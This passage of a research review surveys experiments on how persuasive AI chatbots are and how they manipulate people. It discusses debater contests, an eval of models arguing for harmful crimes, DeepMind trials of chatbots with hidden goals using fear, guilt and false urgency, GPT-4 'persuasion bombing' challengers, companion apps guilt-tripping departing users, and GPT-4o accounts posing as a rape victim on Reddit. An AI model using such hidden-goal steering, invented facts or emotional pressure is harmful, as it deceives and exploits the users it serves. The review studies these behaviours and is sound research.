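Here b is how many points higher people finish, on average, for each extra point they start with, compared with others in their group. If b is 0.8, the effect is 16 − 0.8 × 4 = 12.8 points. A simpler method subtracts the gardening group's change from the chatbot group's change, which gives 14 − 2 = 12. This treats b as 1, which assumes that the whole 4-point starting gap would last, but part of a gap that arises by chance usually disappears.

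The adjustment also makes the estimate more precise. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a plain comparison of final ratings has a margin of error of about 7 points. Starting beliefs predict much of the variation in final ones, and removing that part reduces the standard deviation to 15 and the margin to about 4 points. The 95 percent confidence interval for the chatbot's effect then runs from 8.6 to 17.0.

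An average shift of 12.8 points could mean that every saver moved by about 13 points, or that one saver in eight went from complete disagreement to complete agreement while the rest did not move. The second result would be much more valuable to a company selling a fund.

### Written arguments and live conversations

In April 2024 Anthropic published a simpler version of this experiment as *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. The researchers chose 28 topics on which few people have firm views, such as ethical rules for space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Three people and several Claude models wrote arguments of about 250 words for each claim. The human writers knew that the most persuasive among them would earn a bonus. Other participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and then rated their support again.

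Newer generations of Claude changed readers' views more than older ones did. Human writers scored highest, but their lead over the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was too small to distinguish from chance. Most readers either kept the same rating or raised it by one point.

As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against undisputed facts, such as the freezing point of water. Ratings hardly changed, which suggests that people weren't answering carelessly. But this control couldn't show how many participants raised their ratings on space exploration just to be agreeable, because people feel little pressure to be agreeable about undisputed facts.

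A control group that chats about a neutral topic, such as gardening, has a similar weakness. It accounts for changes in opinion over time and for the effect of chatting itself, but its members hear no argument that they might feel obliged to reward by reporting a change of mind. Comparing a chatbot with human persuaders handles this better, because both groups hear an argument and can guess what the persuader wants. The result then depends on which humans the researchers recruited, and Anthropic acknowledged that its writers were not experts in persuasion.

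Anthropic's readers also could not reply to what they read. In a conversation, a person can object and the chatbot can address that objection. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) reports that in an experiment with more than 42,000 people in the UK, conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than single messages, depending on the model.

The choice of topic also affects how much persuasion a study measures. People have less of a position to defend on a subject they have never thought about, such as space ethics, than on a party they have voted for over thirty years. Their starting score also limits the measured change, since a person who starts at 95 on a 100-point scale can rise by only 5 points.

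Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether chatbots could change people's views of political candidates, a subject on which many had already made up their minds. During the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, they randomly assigned people to talk to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. In the United States, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the effects on voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate were around 10 points. The American effects may have been smaller largely because Americans had been arguing about Trump for nine years.

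Even the American effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements, though such advertisements have little effect. Kalla and Broockman's best estimate of the persuasive effect of campaign contact in American general elections was zero. Lin and colleagues' participants had also agreed to have a conversation about a candidate, whereas people can skip an advertisement.

### Rough parity in seven studies

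*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared language models directly with human persuaders. The studies had 17,422 participants and provided 12 estimates. On average the models were more persuasive by g = 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09, so any average difference was very small.

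Hölbling and colleagues attribute about 76 percent of the variation in results to real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Some experiments tested GPT-3 and others Claude 3.7, some used one message and others a conversation, and the topics ranged from vaccination to quiz questions. The outcomes they measured also differed. Two of the 12 estimates used readers' ratings of how effective a message was, rather than the readers' own beliefs.

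Hölbling and colleagues then analysed the model, the format and the subject together. These accounted for 82 percent of the differences between studies, and the language models did much better against humans in conversations than in single messages. But the analysis estimated six numbers from 12 results, and Hölbling and colleagues warn that it may fit chance patterns in the data. It also implied that the GPT-3 family did better against humans than the GPT-4 family, which is hard to believe. The analysis is therefore weak evidence that conversation gives AI an advantage.

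They also stopped searching for studies in May 2025, so their average describes an earlier generation of models, mostly matched against people who don't persuade for a living.

### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tried to give humans the best possible chance against AI. Several of the researchers were at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The team ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners, and first released the results in June 2026. Three experiments were about British policy and one was about donations to charity.

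In the policy experiments, listeners rated one of ten policy proposals from 0 to 100, typed back and forth with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a human or an AI. The control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The analysis adjusted for starting beliefs, as in the savers' example. It also allowed for differences between issues and for some people being more persuasive, or more easily persuaded, than others.

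The ordinary persuaders were 132 people from an online research panel. Another 87 persuaders were the top performers in a three-week tournament that began with 1,154 entrants. The 19 professional canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policies to argue for, and the researchers paid them to prepare for an average of eight hours. The best persuaders among the debaters, the canvassers and the tournament's top performers could win up to £1,000.

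| Human persuaders | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual human did better than the AI average once the researchers allowed for luck. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent for the various groups of human persuaders.

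The coached debaters were 43 people from the original group who returned for a second experiment. Over two four-hour sessions, they practised against the AI that had beaten them, saw how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They then made about 50% more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1 point, which could easily be due to chance.

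An AI wrote about 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while a debater wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The researchers therefore also tested an AI held to roughly human length and speed. It lost its lead over the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with a confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6) but still matched them, even though they were world-class and had spent hours studying it. The limits also cut the number of claims it made, so this comparison can't show whether length, speed or the number of claims mattered most.

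The setting favoured the AI in some respects. Professional canvassers had to type instead of talk. Nobody could paste in a prepared answer, which kept out AI-written text but also slowed the humans down. The persuaders and listeners were strangers, so the experiments can't show whether an AI would persuade someone better than their sister or doctor.

A person can also move from 40 to 55 on a questionnaire without acting differently, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI's effects on attitudes and on actions were uncorrelated. In the fourth experiment, they gave each listener a £1 bonus and the chance to donate some of it to Save the Children. The 18 canvassers, from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, increased donations by 6.6 pence per listener compared with the control, and the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

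That is about three times as much, and the money was real. But Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, points out that donors were giving away fractions of a pound and might behave differently with a large sum. They had also only just received the pound from the researchers. A saver deciding about £20,000 of their own would have much more reason to hesitate.

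The timing of the measurement made the largest difference. In September 2026, the researchers asked listeners from the policy experiments to rate the same proposals again, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 did so. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The charity experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. An experiment can therefore find that AI persuades people strongly right after a conversation, but may find very little effect most of a year later.

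### Counting attempts instead of successes

Researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could persuade real people to kidnap someone. They could use another language model as the listener, but models are poor substitutes for people. When Anthropic had models judge how persuasive its arguments were, the models' scores did not correlate well with people's. The models may have favoured their own writing, or agreed too readily with whatever they read.

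Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025), in *It's the Thought that Counts*, measure how often a model tries to persuade rather than how often it succeeds. The AI safety organisation FAR.AI helped develop their test, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. The researchers argue that an attempt that fails on one listener may work on someone more vulnerable, and that even a low success rate would be serious if the subject were terrorism.

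The test instructs a model to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, who starts out disagreeing, and the conversation lasts three rounds. Another copy of GPT-4o labels each of the persuader's messages as an attempt to persuade or not, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The test uses 600 statements in six categories, ranging from harmless opinions ("Cake is better than pie") to incitement to serious crimes.

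Every model argued for the harmless statements. GPT-4o tried to persuade the user of 59 of the 100 most harmful ones, but it refused every time Kowal and colleagues asked it to help directly with the same acts. Its developers had apparently trained it to refuse to help with crimes, but had not trained it as well to refuse to persuade someone to commit them. Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro made attempts in about 30 percent of the most harmful cases, while OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini almost always refused. After Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to remove its safeguards, the copy made attempts on 93 to 100 percent of the statements, depending on the type of crime.

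These figures go out of date quickly. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics*, the team's August 2025 summary, reports that Google started working on the problem after hearing about the results, and that a newer version of Gemini 2.5 was at least 50 percentage points less willing to argue for extreme statements than earlier versions. A company can evidently change a model's willingness within months, so this kind of test is useful for checking whether it has.

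The labels seem fairly reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample chosen to include difficult cases, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.66, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When four other judges replaced GPT-4o, they put GPT-4o's own attempt rate on the most harmful statements between 56 and 65 percent, which doesn't change the conclusion. GPT-4o was much worse at judging how hard a model was trying to persuade, and did no better than guessing on a 100-point scale of intensity.

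The test used by Kowal and colleagues tells the model to persuade, so it measures whether the model obeys a bad instruction. They accept that a model which gained a user's trust and then exploited it would be a different problem. They define an attempt broadly, as any content that apparently aims to shape someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, so both a threat and a patient explanation of why light travels faster than sound count as attempts.

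### Outside the laboratory

In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay published in November, Tadepalli (2026) accepts the experimental results showing that AI persuades better than champion debaters, but denies that they carry over to ordinary life. He argues that if every political campaign and intelligence agency had superhuman persuasion, we should expect to see its effects, and he finds no evidence of them.

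Simon's explanation is that persuading people is the "easy" part. Getting their attention is much harder, and the experiments skip that step by paying people to take part. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. Generating a chatbot's text costs almost nothing, so if AI saves only a quarter to a half, most of the money must be spent on something else.

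Rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose a campaign got 2 percent of voters to talk to its chatbot for 15 minutes, and 1.9 points of the effect lasted until polling day, the amount that remained in Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up. The electorate's average attitude would shift by 0.02 × 1.9, or about 0.04 points on a 100-point scale.

However, people do use some chatbots without being paid to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. The company that runs such a chatbot already has an audience. If half the electorate had one persuasive conversation with it, the same arithmetic would give a shift of nearly one point. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would add to this shift or people would get used to them. The experiments' setting is also fairly close to that of the saver, who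 has already opened the chat and wants advice.

The absence of visible effects is weaker evidence than Tadepalli suggests. A one-point shift would be hidden by the other things that move an electorate, and nobody can rerun an election without chatbots for comparison. If rival campaigns used equally good systems, their efforts might also partly cancel out. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, but this shows only that they expect it to work.

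Linch suggests that laboratories may understate what the models can do, because ethical rules stop researchers from letting them lie freely. OpenAI had contractors rate GPT-4o's arguments in the style of a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and the model scored at about the 78th percentile of human users. Researchers from Zurich then secretly ran GPT-4o on the forum itself, where its accounts, which posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor among others, reached about the 98th percentile. The first percentile is based on contractors' ratings and the second on changed minds, so they aren't strictly comparable. The forum's members had also asked to hear opposing arguments, so it was easy to get their attention.

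Even so, Linch trusts his impression of the wider world more than the experiments, and puts current AI somewhere between an average person and an average professional persuader. His estimate is meant to cover everything from novels to diplomacy, and for that range it is reasonable. But for a private typed conversation with a willing listener, the controlled experiments are better evidence than a general impression.

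### What the effect leaves out

Simon presents these experiments as evidence of rational persuasion rather than manipulation, but they measure only how much people's opinions changed. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) more cautiously assumes that people and AI systems instructed to change someone's opinion will probably use both rational and manipulative strategies.

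Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that information density, the average number of checkable claims per conversation, accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasive effect. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75 percent. With only 13 groups, that difference deserves some caution, but listeners also seemed largely unable to tell when the facts were wrong. Their sense that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (r = .05).

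The researchers offer several explanations for why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Both can be rational persuasion if the claims are true and relevant. Listeners may also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, as some of Petty and Cacioppo's students apparently did with nine weak arguments. All three would raise the final ratings in the same way, so the data can't separate them.

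The formula also has no term for the reasons a message gives. If the company sent half its savers the fair comparison and the other half the invented statistic, both messages could produce an effect of 12.8 points with the same margin of error. Measuring the effect again several months later wouldn't reliably distinguish them either, because a saver can think carefully about an invented statistic, and Petty and Cacioppo's theory predicts that careful thought makes attitudes last.

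## What language models do when they persuade

A change in people's ratings shows that a conversation persuaded them, but not which part of it did. To find out, researchers can instruct a model to argue in different ways and randomly assign people to the versions. They can also count features of the transcripts, such as factual claims or appeals to guilt, and check whether ratings changed more in conversations with more of these features. Random assignment gives better evidence about causes, but an instruction can change several things at once. For example, a model told to tell stories will probably also mention fewer facts.

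### Facts beat stories

A year before the contest with champion debaters, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) compared eight ways of arguing. Its three experiments involved 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Each model received one of eight instructions at random. The basic one told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Six others named a technique:

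- information, which means giving plenty of high-quality facts and evidence
- storytelling
- norms, which means showing that other people agree
- moral reframing, which ties the argument to the listener's own moral values
- deep canvassing, which means drawing out the listener's views before arguing
- debate, a mixture of devices taken from speeches in the British parliament.

The last instruction described all six techniques and let the model choose.

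The instruction to use information worked best, moving people 10.6 points on a 100-point scale compared with the control group. The basic instruction, which simply told the model to be persuasive, moved them 8.3 points, and the second-best instruction beat the basic one by only 1.4 points. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the basic instruction, although both have worked well in earlier research. Deep canvassing may have suffered because a model that spends its first few messages listening has less time to argue.

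The researchers also had GPT-4o count the checkable claims in about 91,000 conversations. Its counts agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers (r = .87). Instructions that led to more claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. Information density explained 44 percent of the variation in persuasive effect across all combinations of model, training and instruction, and 75 percent among models with their developers' own training.

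However, the researchers randomly assigned the instructions each model received, not the number of claims it made. A model told to use evidence might also pick better points or explain them more clearly. The experiments therefore show that telling a model to use evidence makes it more persuasive, and that the number of claims is probably the main reason.

### Little gain from personal details

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalising a model's arguments to each listener, a common worry about AI persuasion, added 0.43 points on average (confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64). They tested three methods, and none added more than one point. They gave models the listener's starting rating and written explanation of it, trained models on conversations that included details such as age, education and party, and trained a separate model to choose replies using the same details.

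Every model could read and answer what the listener typed, so the comparison measures only what extra background information added to a live conversation. It doesn't show that responding to the individual is useless.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training could matter more. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an August 2024 version that was probably the same size.

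One part of the study closely resembles the earlier example of a company choosing the best of 100 messages. The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would persuade the listener. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model selected the one it scored highest. This raised the persuasive effect of two open models from Meta by 2.3 points on average. The smaller model went from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the same as the older GPT-4o.

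Selecting replies in this way also added about one claim per conversation and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. The reward model was trained only to predict changes of opinion, not to favour facts or falsehoods. Selection made the commercial models just 0.6 points more persuasive, possibly because their 12 or 20 candidate replies were too similar for the choice to matter much.

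When the researchers instead trained the open models to copy about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, the models' claims became 4.9 percentage points more accurate, but the models didn't become more persuasive.

### More claims, fewer of them true

The researchers had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate the accuracy of all 466,769 claims on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings correlated well with those of human fact-checkers (r = .84). It rated 81 percent of the claims as more accurate than not, but accuracy fell when the most persuasive models received the most persuasive instruction.

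| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, told to give information |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to give information, and fewer than 10 otherwise. A model that has to find 25 facts about a topic like private school fees may run out of good ones.

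The researchers also picked out the 500 conversations that they expected to be the most persuasive, based on the model, training and instruction used. These moved people 15.9 points. They contained 22.1 claims on average, of which 29.7 percent (six or seven claims) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0 percent (about one claim) were inaccurate.

The researchers concluded that inaccuracy was more likely to be a by-product of making many claims than a cause of persuasion. In one version of the second experiment, they told a large Meta model to make up information. It persuaded people no better than the same model with the ordinary information instruction, and possibly slightly worse. They also found no sign that conversations with more inaccurate claims were more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

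That is probably right, but the test with made-up information was weak. The instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so the two versions of the model produced similar claims. A by-product can also still do harm. If false claims persuade about as well as true ones, a company that selects for persuasion will get whatever mix of the two its model produces.

### Guilt, fear and blame on request

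None of these eight instructions was to frighten people or make them feel guilty. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro such instructions in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on finance and one on health.

About a third of the participants talked to a chatbot that was instructed to pursue a hidden goal using manipulative cues, which are recognisable tactics such as false urgency. Another third talked to a chatbot that had a similar hidden goal but was not instructed to use these cues, and was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The rest turned over cards that argued for one side instead of talking to a chatbot.

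The finance experiments came close to the saver's situation. Participants divided an imaginary $1,000 (or the local equivalent) between a stable fund and a risky one, discussed the choice with a chatbot that secretly favoured one of them, and then divided the money again. Afterwards they could invest a bonus of about a dollar in the strategy they had chosen. In the policy experiments, participants could sign a petition and give up part of a bonus to a campaign group. In the health experiments, participants chose between two food supplements, one stronger but riskier than the other, and could give up part of a bonus for a trial supply. Participants learned only at the end that the funds, groups and supplements were fictitious.

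The researchers counted two kinds of belief change. People who began on the opposite side "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who began on the favoured side, or exactly in the middle, "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale.

| Outcome | Cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and requested cues |
|---|---|---|---|
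| Policy, flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy, strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance, flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance, strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance, invested the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health, flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health, strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% |

On policy and finance, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did. On health, the chatbot that wasn't asked to use cues strengthened fewer people's beliefs than the cards did. The health cards, which took the form of user reviews, worked better than the policy and finance cards. Participants also found the health chatbot more repetitive and less knowledgeable. Akbulut and colleagues think Gemini's built-in caution about medical topics may explain this.

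Asking a chatbot to use manipulative cues made surprisingly little difference. On policy, it had no significant effect on any outcome. On finance, it strengthened more people's beliefs, but it didn't flip significantly more people or get more of them to invest. The effect was clearest on health, where 55 percent of people flipped instead of 41 percent.

The researchers then counted the cues, though only in the policy conversations. They used a model judge, which was unreliable on difficult cases, to look for eight of them:

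- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- othering and maligning, which means blaming or disparaging an out-group
- doubt about the environment, which means undermining trust in the people, institutions or media around the user
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity.

The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it had only a hidden goal. Fear, guilt and maligning were the most common. In separate simulated conversations, where another language model played the participant, the rates were 64.5 and 22.3 percent. When the model was told only to help the simulated participant decide, the rate was 1.9 percent. A hidden goal therefore seems to lead the model to use some manipulative cues even when nobody asks for them.

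In the real policy conversations, the chatbot asked to use cues did so in about three and a half times as many replies as the chatbot that wasn't asked, yet the two changed people's minds about equally often. Perhaps some cues helped and others backfired. Akbulut and colleagues found that people were less likely to move towards the model's position when the conversation contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it contained maligning or encouraged doubt about their surroundings.

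The researchers did not correct these correlations for multiple comparisons. If they compared all eight cues with four outcomes, one or two of the 32 correlations would probably look significant by chance. They also revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data. More importantly, they did not assign the cues at random. A model may use guilt because the other person is resisting, and the correlation would then be little evidence of what guilt does. The finding on guilt does fit O'Keefe's review of human persuaders, in which more explicit guilt appeals persuaded people less.

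Participants generally didn't see the chatbot as working against them. On a scale from 1 to 5, people in the finance experiments gave an average of 3.8 to the statement that its main priority was helping them make the best decision. Both chatbots had a hidden goal, and their averages were almost identical.

Outcomes in India also differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to commit themselves by signing, paying or seeking advice, even though fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

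The experiments had no group that talked to an honest, balanced chatbot, so we can't tell how much of the chatbots' advantage over the cards came from the hidden goal and how much from the conversation itself. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people in the finance experiments may have engaged more deeply with the technical details when they could discuss them. Some of the 62 percent who flipped may therefore have learned something useful about funds, even though the chatbot was steering them toward a particular answer.

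### A hidden goal may be enough

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, had 233 people discuss a financial or emotional decision with one of three chatbots. One was neutral, one had a hidden goal of steering people towards a harmful option, and one had the same hidden goal plus a set of explicit psychological strategies. Both manipulative chatbots moved people towards the harmful options, and the one without the strategies worked nearly as well as the one with them.

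The study had only about 39 people for each chatbot and type of decision, so it could easily have missed a difference of 15 or 20 percentage points. This makes it weak evidence that the strategies added nothing, though its findings are consistent with the DeepMind results on policy.

The strategies may also have made the chatbot's influence easier to notice. Among people making financial decisions, 29 percent of those who talked to the chatbot with strategies reported signs of influence, such as an ulterior motive, compared with 13 percent of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .27). Most people reported no such signs, and 79 percent said the chatbot with strategies was helpful, compared with 98 percent for the neutral one.

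A hidden goal can be benign. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, which presents a framework called PUPPET, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) had 1,035 people in the US and the UK choose an everyday question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discuss it with GPT-4o. In two of the six groups, the chatbot had no hidden incentive. In another two, it had an incentive that served its owner, such as getting people to spend money, hand over personal data or depend on the chatbot. In the remaining two, it had a prosocial incentive, such as pointing out cheaper options or encouraging people to seek support from friends. In all four groups with a hidden incentive, the researchers gave the model tactics drawn at random from the same list, which included guilt, flattery and scarcity.

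People moved about 10 points towards the harmful incentives but less than 3 points in either direction when the incentive was prosocial. The groups without a hidden incentive moved 1.4 points on average. One explanation, which Shen and colleagues favour, is that many people already agreed that they should rest more or protect their data, so they had less room to move. The difference may not mean that chatbots are better at leading people astray than at helping them.

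The paper's results for the prosocial groups are also inconsistent. It reports that these groups moved slightly away from the incentive, but its overall average for the four groups with incentives, 5.8 points, is correct only if they moved slightly towards it. Their shift was small either way. A later version of the paper omits this comparison from its main text, so it is best to treat the difference as provisional.

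Half of the groups talked to a chatbot that had the participant's profile, including personality, moral values and goals in life. This personalisation made no significant difference to how much participants were persuaded, as Hackenburg and colleagues also found for political issues. The evidence is still limited to single conversations, and a chatbot that had talked with someone for a year might personalise more effectively.

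### When people object or try to leave

The cues in these experiments came from researchers' instructions. Other researchers have looked at how ordinary products behave when a user resists.

In 2025, Steven Randazzo and colleagues reported on 244 management consultants who used GPT-4 to work on a business problem. When some tried to check its answers by questioning its facts, pointing out mistakes or disagreeing with its conclusions, the model often responded with more rhetoric. It apologised and reassured them, which could restore its credibility, and it supported its recommendation with more figures and tidy comparisons. The researchers described these responses using Aristotle's ethos, pathos and logos, and called the overall pattern "persuasion bombing".

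A good human adviser would also give more reasons when challenged, if the advice was sound, so the pattern is worrying only to the extent that the model defended wrong answers as readily as right ones. The study observed consultants and the model without randomly assigning different responses, so it can't show how much the extra rhetoric changed anyone's mind. GPT-4 is also several generations old. But the study does raise a practical problem with testing a chatbot's advice by arguing with it, because the saver who asks "Are you sure?" may get ten more claims, and adding claims seems to be what persuades people.

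Julian De Freitas and colleagues examined 1,200 farewells on popular companion apps, whose chatbots act as friends or romantic partners. They found that the chatbots answered 37 percent of the farewells with an emotionally manipulative message. Some chatbots made users feel guilty about leaving, some hinted at something interesting that the user would miss, and some carried on as though the user had not said goodbye. A few wrote as if they were physically holding the user back.

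The team then tested such messages on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. The most effective messages increased engagement after the goodbye to as much as 14 times the level seen with an ordinary farewell. People stayed out of curiosity or annoyance rather than enjoyment, and the pushier messages made them more likely to feel manipulated and want to stop using the app.

This is compatible with the DeepMind finding that guilt was associated with less change, because people can stay to argue with a chatbot without agreeing with it. Someone who types "I have to go, stop being weird" has stayed in the conversation without accepting anything. A company that earns money from time spent in its app could therefore profit from guilt even if guilt never changed a belief. The saver's company, however, needs the saver to act on what the chatbot says.

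### Persuasion that looks like evidence

Some non-rational persuasion is recognisable, such as when a companion chatbot begs a user to stay, or when a chatbot invents a deadline or tells a voter that everyone on the other side is corrupt. Readers can often point to the sentence that does it, and researchers can train people or models to label such sentences.

Other non-rational persuasion looks like a series of reasons, but the message persuades by making many claims, choosing them selectively or inventing them. These methods often occur together, but each is flawed in a different way.

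A message persuades by volume if its length sways people more than its content does. In Petty and Cacioppo's study, nine weak arguments persuaded some students this way. A language model can make 25 claims in nine minutes on almost any subject, which few people could do even in their own field.

Selection means leaving out the facts that point the other way. Researchers build this into almost every persuasion experiment by telling the model which side to argue for. The DeepMind cards were deliberately one-sided too. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how many claims the models made and how many were accurate, but not what the models left out.

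A language model can persuade people with invented reasons, such as a made-up statistic. It can do this without any plan to deceive, but a listener who can't check the statistic is still misled.

Almost all of the eight cues that Akbulut and colleagues counted are of the recognisable kind. Of the saver's five bad messages, only the false deadline clearly matches one of them. The list doesn't include flattery, one-sided facts, made-up research or forty claims in a row. The chatbot with only a hidden goal used cues in 8.8 percent of its replies, and the other 91.2 percent may have contained fair arguments, slanted ones or some of each. This could also explain why requesting cues added so little. Both chatbots argued for one side throughout, and if that was what moved people, adding cues such as guilt would make little difference.

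### Reasonable listeners and unreliable facts

These findings can be read as reassuring. Models persuade best when they give people information, and worse when they tell stories or appeal to moral values. Knowing someone's personality adds almost nothing. Lin and colleagues' election chatbots also persuaded voters mainly with facts and evidence. People who were open to reasons and resistant to tricks would respond in roughly this way. Most of the claims were also true, so someone who gave them some weight would usually have been right to.

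People also didn't give each claim much weight. An extra claim raised the average rating by 0.3 points on the 100-point scale, for example from 50 to 50.3. If we treat ratings as probabilities, which is a rough comparison at best, that is a likelihood ratio of only about 1.01. A true, relevant and independent fact would often justify a much higher one. The listeners seem to have been cautious rather than gullible, treating the models much like a talkative stranger who may or may not know the subject.

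How much weight the claims deserved depends on things the listeners couldn't see. They had only a few minutes, and many of the claims concerned figures they had no way of knowing. If people were following the evidence closely, we would expect GPT-4o to have persuaded them less when its accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent, unless the additional true claims made up for the false ones. They may have, since a listener who hears 25 claims at 62 percent accuracy still hears about 15 true ones, compared with at most eight out of ten at 78 percent. So persuasion could have risen because people responded only to the true claims, or because they responded to the number of claims, whether true or not.

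The contest with debaters gives some reason to prefer the less flattering explanation. Listeners there had almost no idea which persuaders were making things up, so it would have been hard for them to discount false claims. Selective use of facts makes the problem worse, because a model told to argue the opposite case could probably have found 15 true facts for that side too.

Much of the disagreement disappears if we separate whether the listener responds rationally from whether the persuasion is rational. A listener can respond sensibly to what looks like evidence from a usually accurate source and still be the target of non-rational persuasion, if bad reasons would have had the same effect. The reassuring reading would be weaker if a chatbot persuaded people just as well after someone replaced its true claims with the same number of false ones, matched for length and tone. The closest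 these studies came to testing this was instructing the chatbot to make things up, which changed about one claim in forty.

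## Detecting manipulation in the text of a conversation

The counts of fear, guilt and blame in Google DeepMind's experiments came from a language model that read the transcripts and labelled each reply. A text detector like this is cheap and needs no control group, so a company could run it on every conversation its chatbot has. But it can use only the text, and people who read the same text often disagree about whether it is manipulative.

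To build a detector, researchers usually choose a list of manipulation techniques, ask people to label examples, and measure how much the labelers agree. They then train or instruct a model to give the same labels, and test it on text they didn't use to build it.

### Films, courtrooms and reality television

Much of the earlier work dealt with propaganda. *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* (Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues, 2026) describes two collections that researchers still use. One contains news articles in several languages, with labels for the persuasion techniques in each paragraph. The other contains posts on X by diplomats and officials from China, Russia, the United States and the European Union.

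*MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) covers 4,000 two-person dialogues from film scripts. It lists 11 manipulation techniques, such as intimidation, denial and playing the victim. Seventeen students labelled the dialogues, and three of them read each one.

Simple percentages overstate how well labellers agree. Suppose two people each mark one reply in ten as manipulative, purely at random. Both will say no to 81 percent of the replies and yes to 1 percent, so they will agree on 82 percent without having read anything. Cohen's kappa, which Kowal and colleagues also used, allows for this:

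κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If the two people do read the replies and agree on 91 percent, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. By convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 indicate moderate agreement and values from 0.61 to 0.80 indicate substantial agreement. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement among three or more labellers, and Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure.

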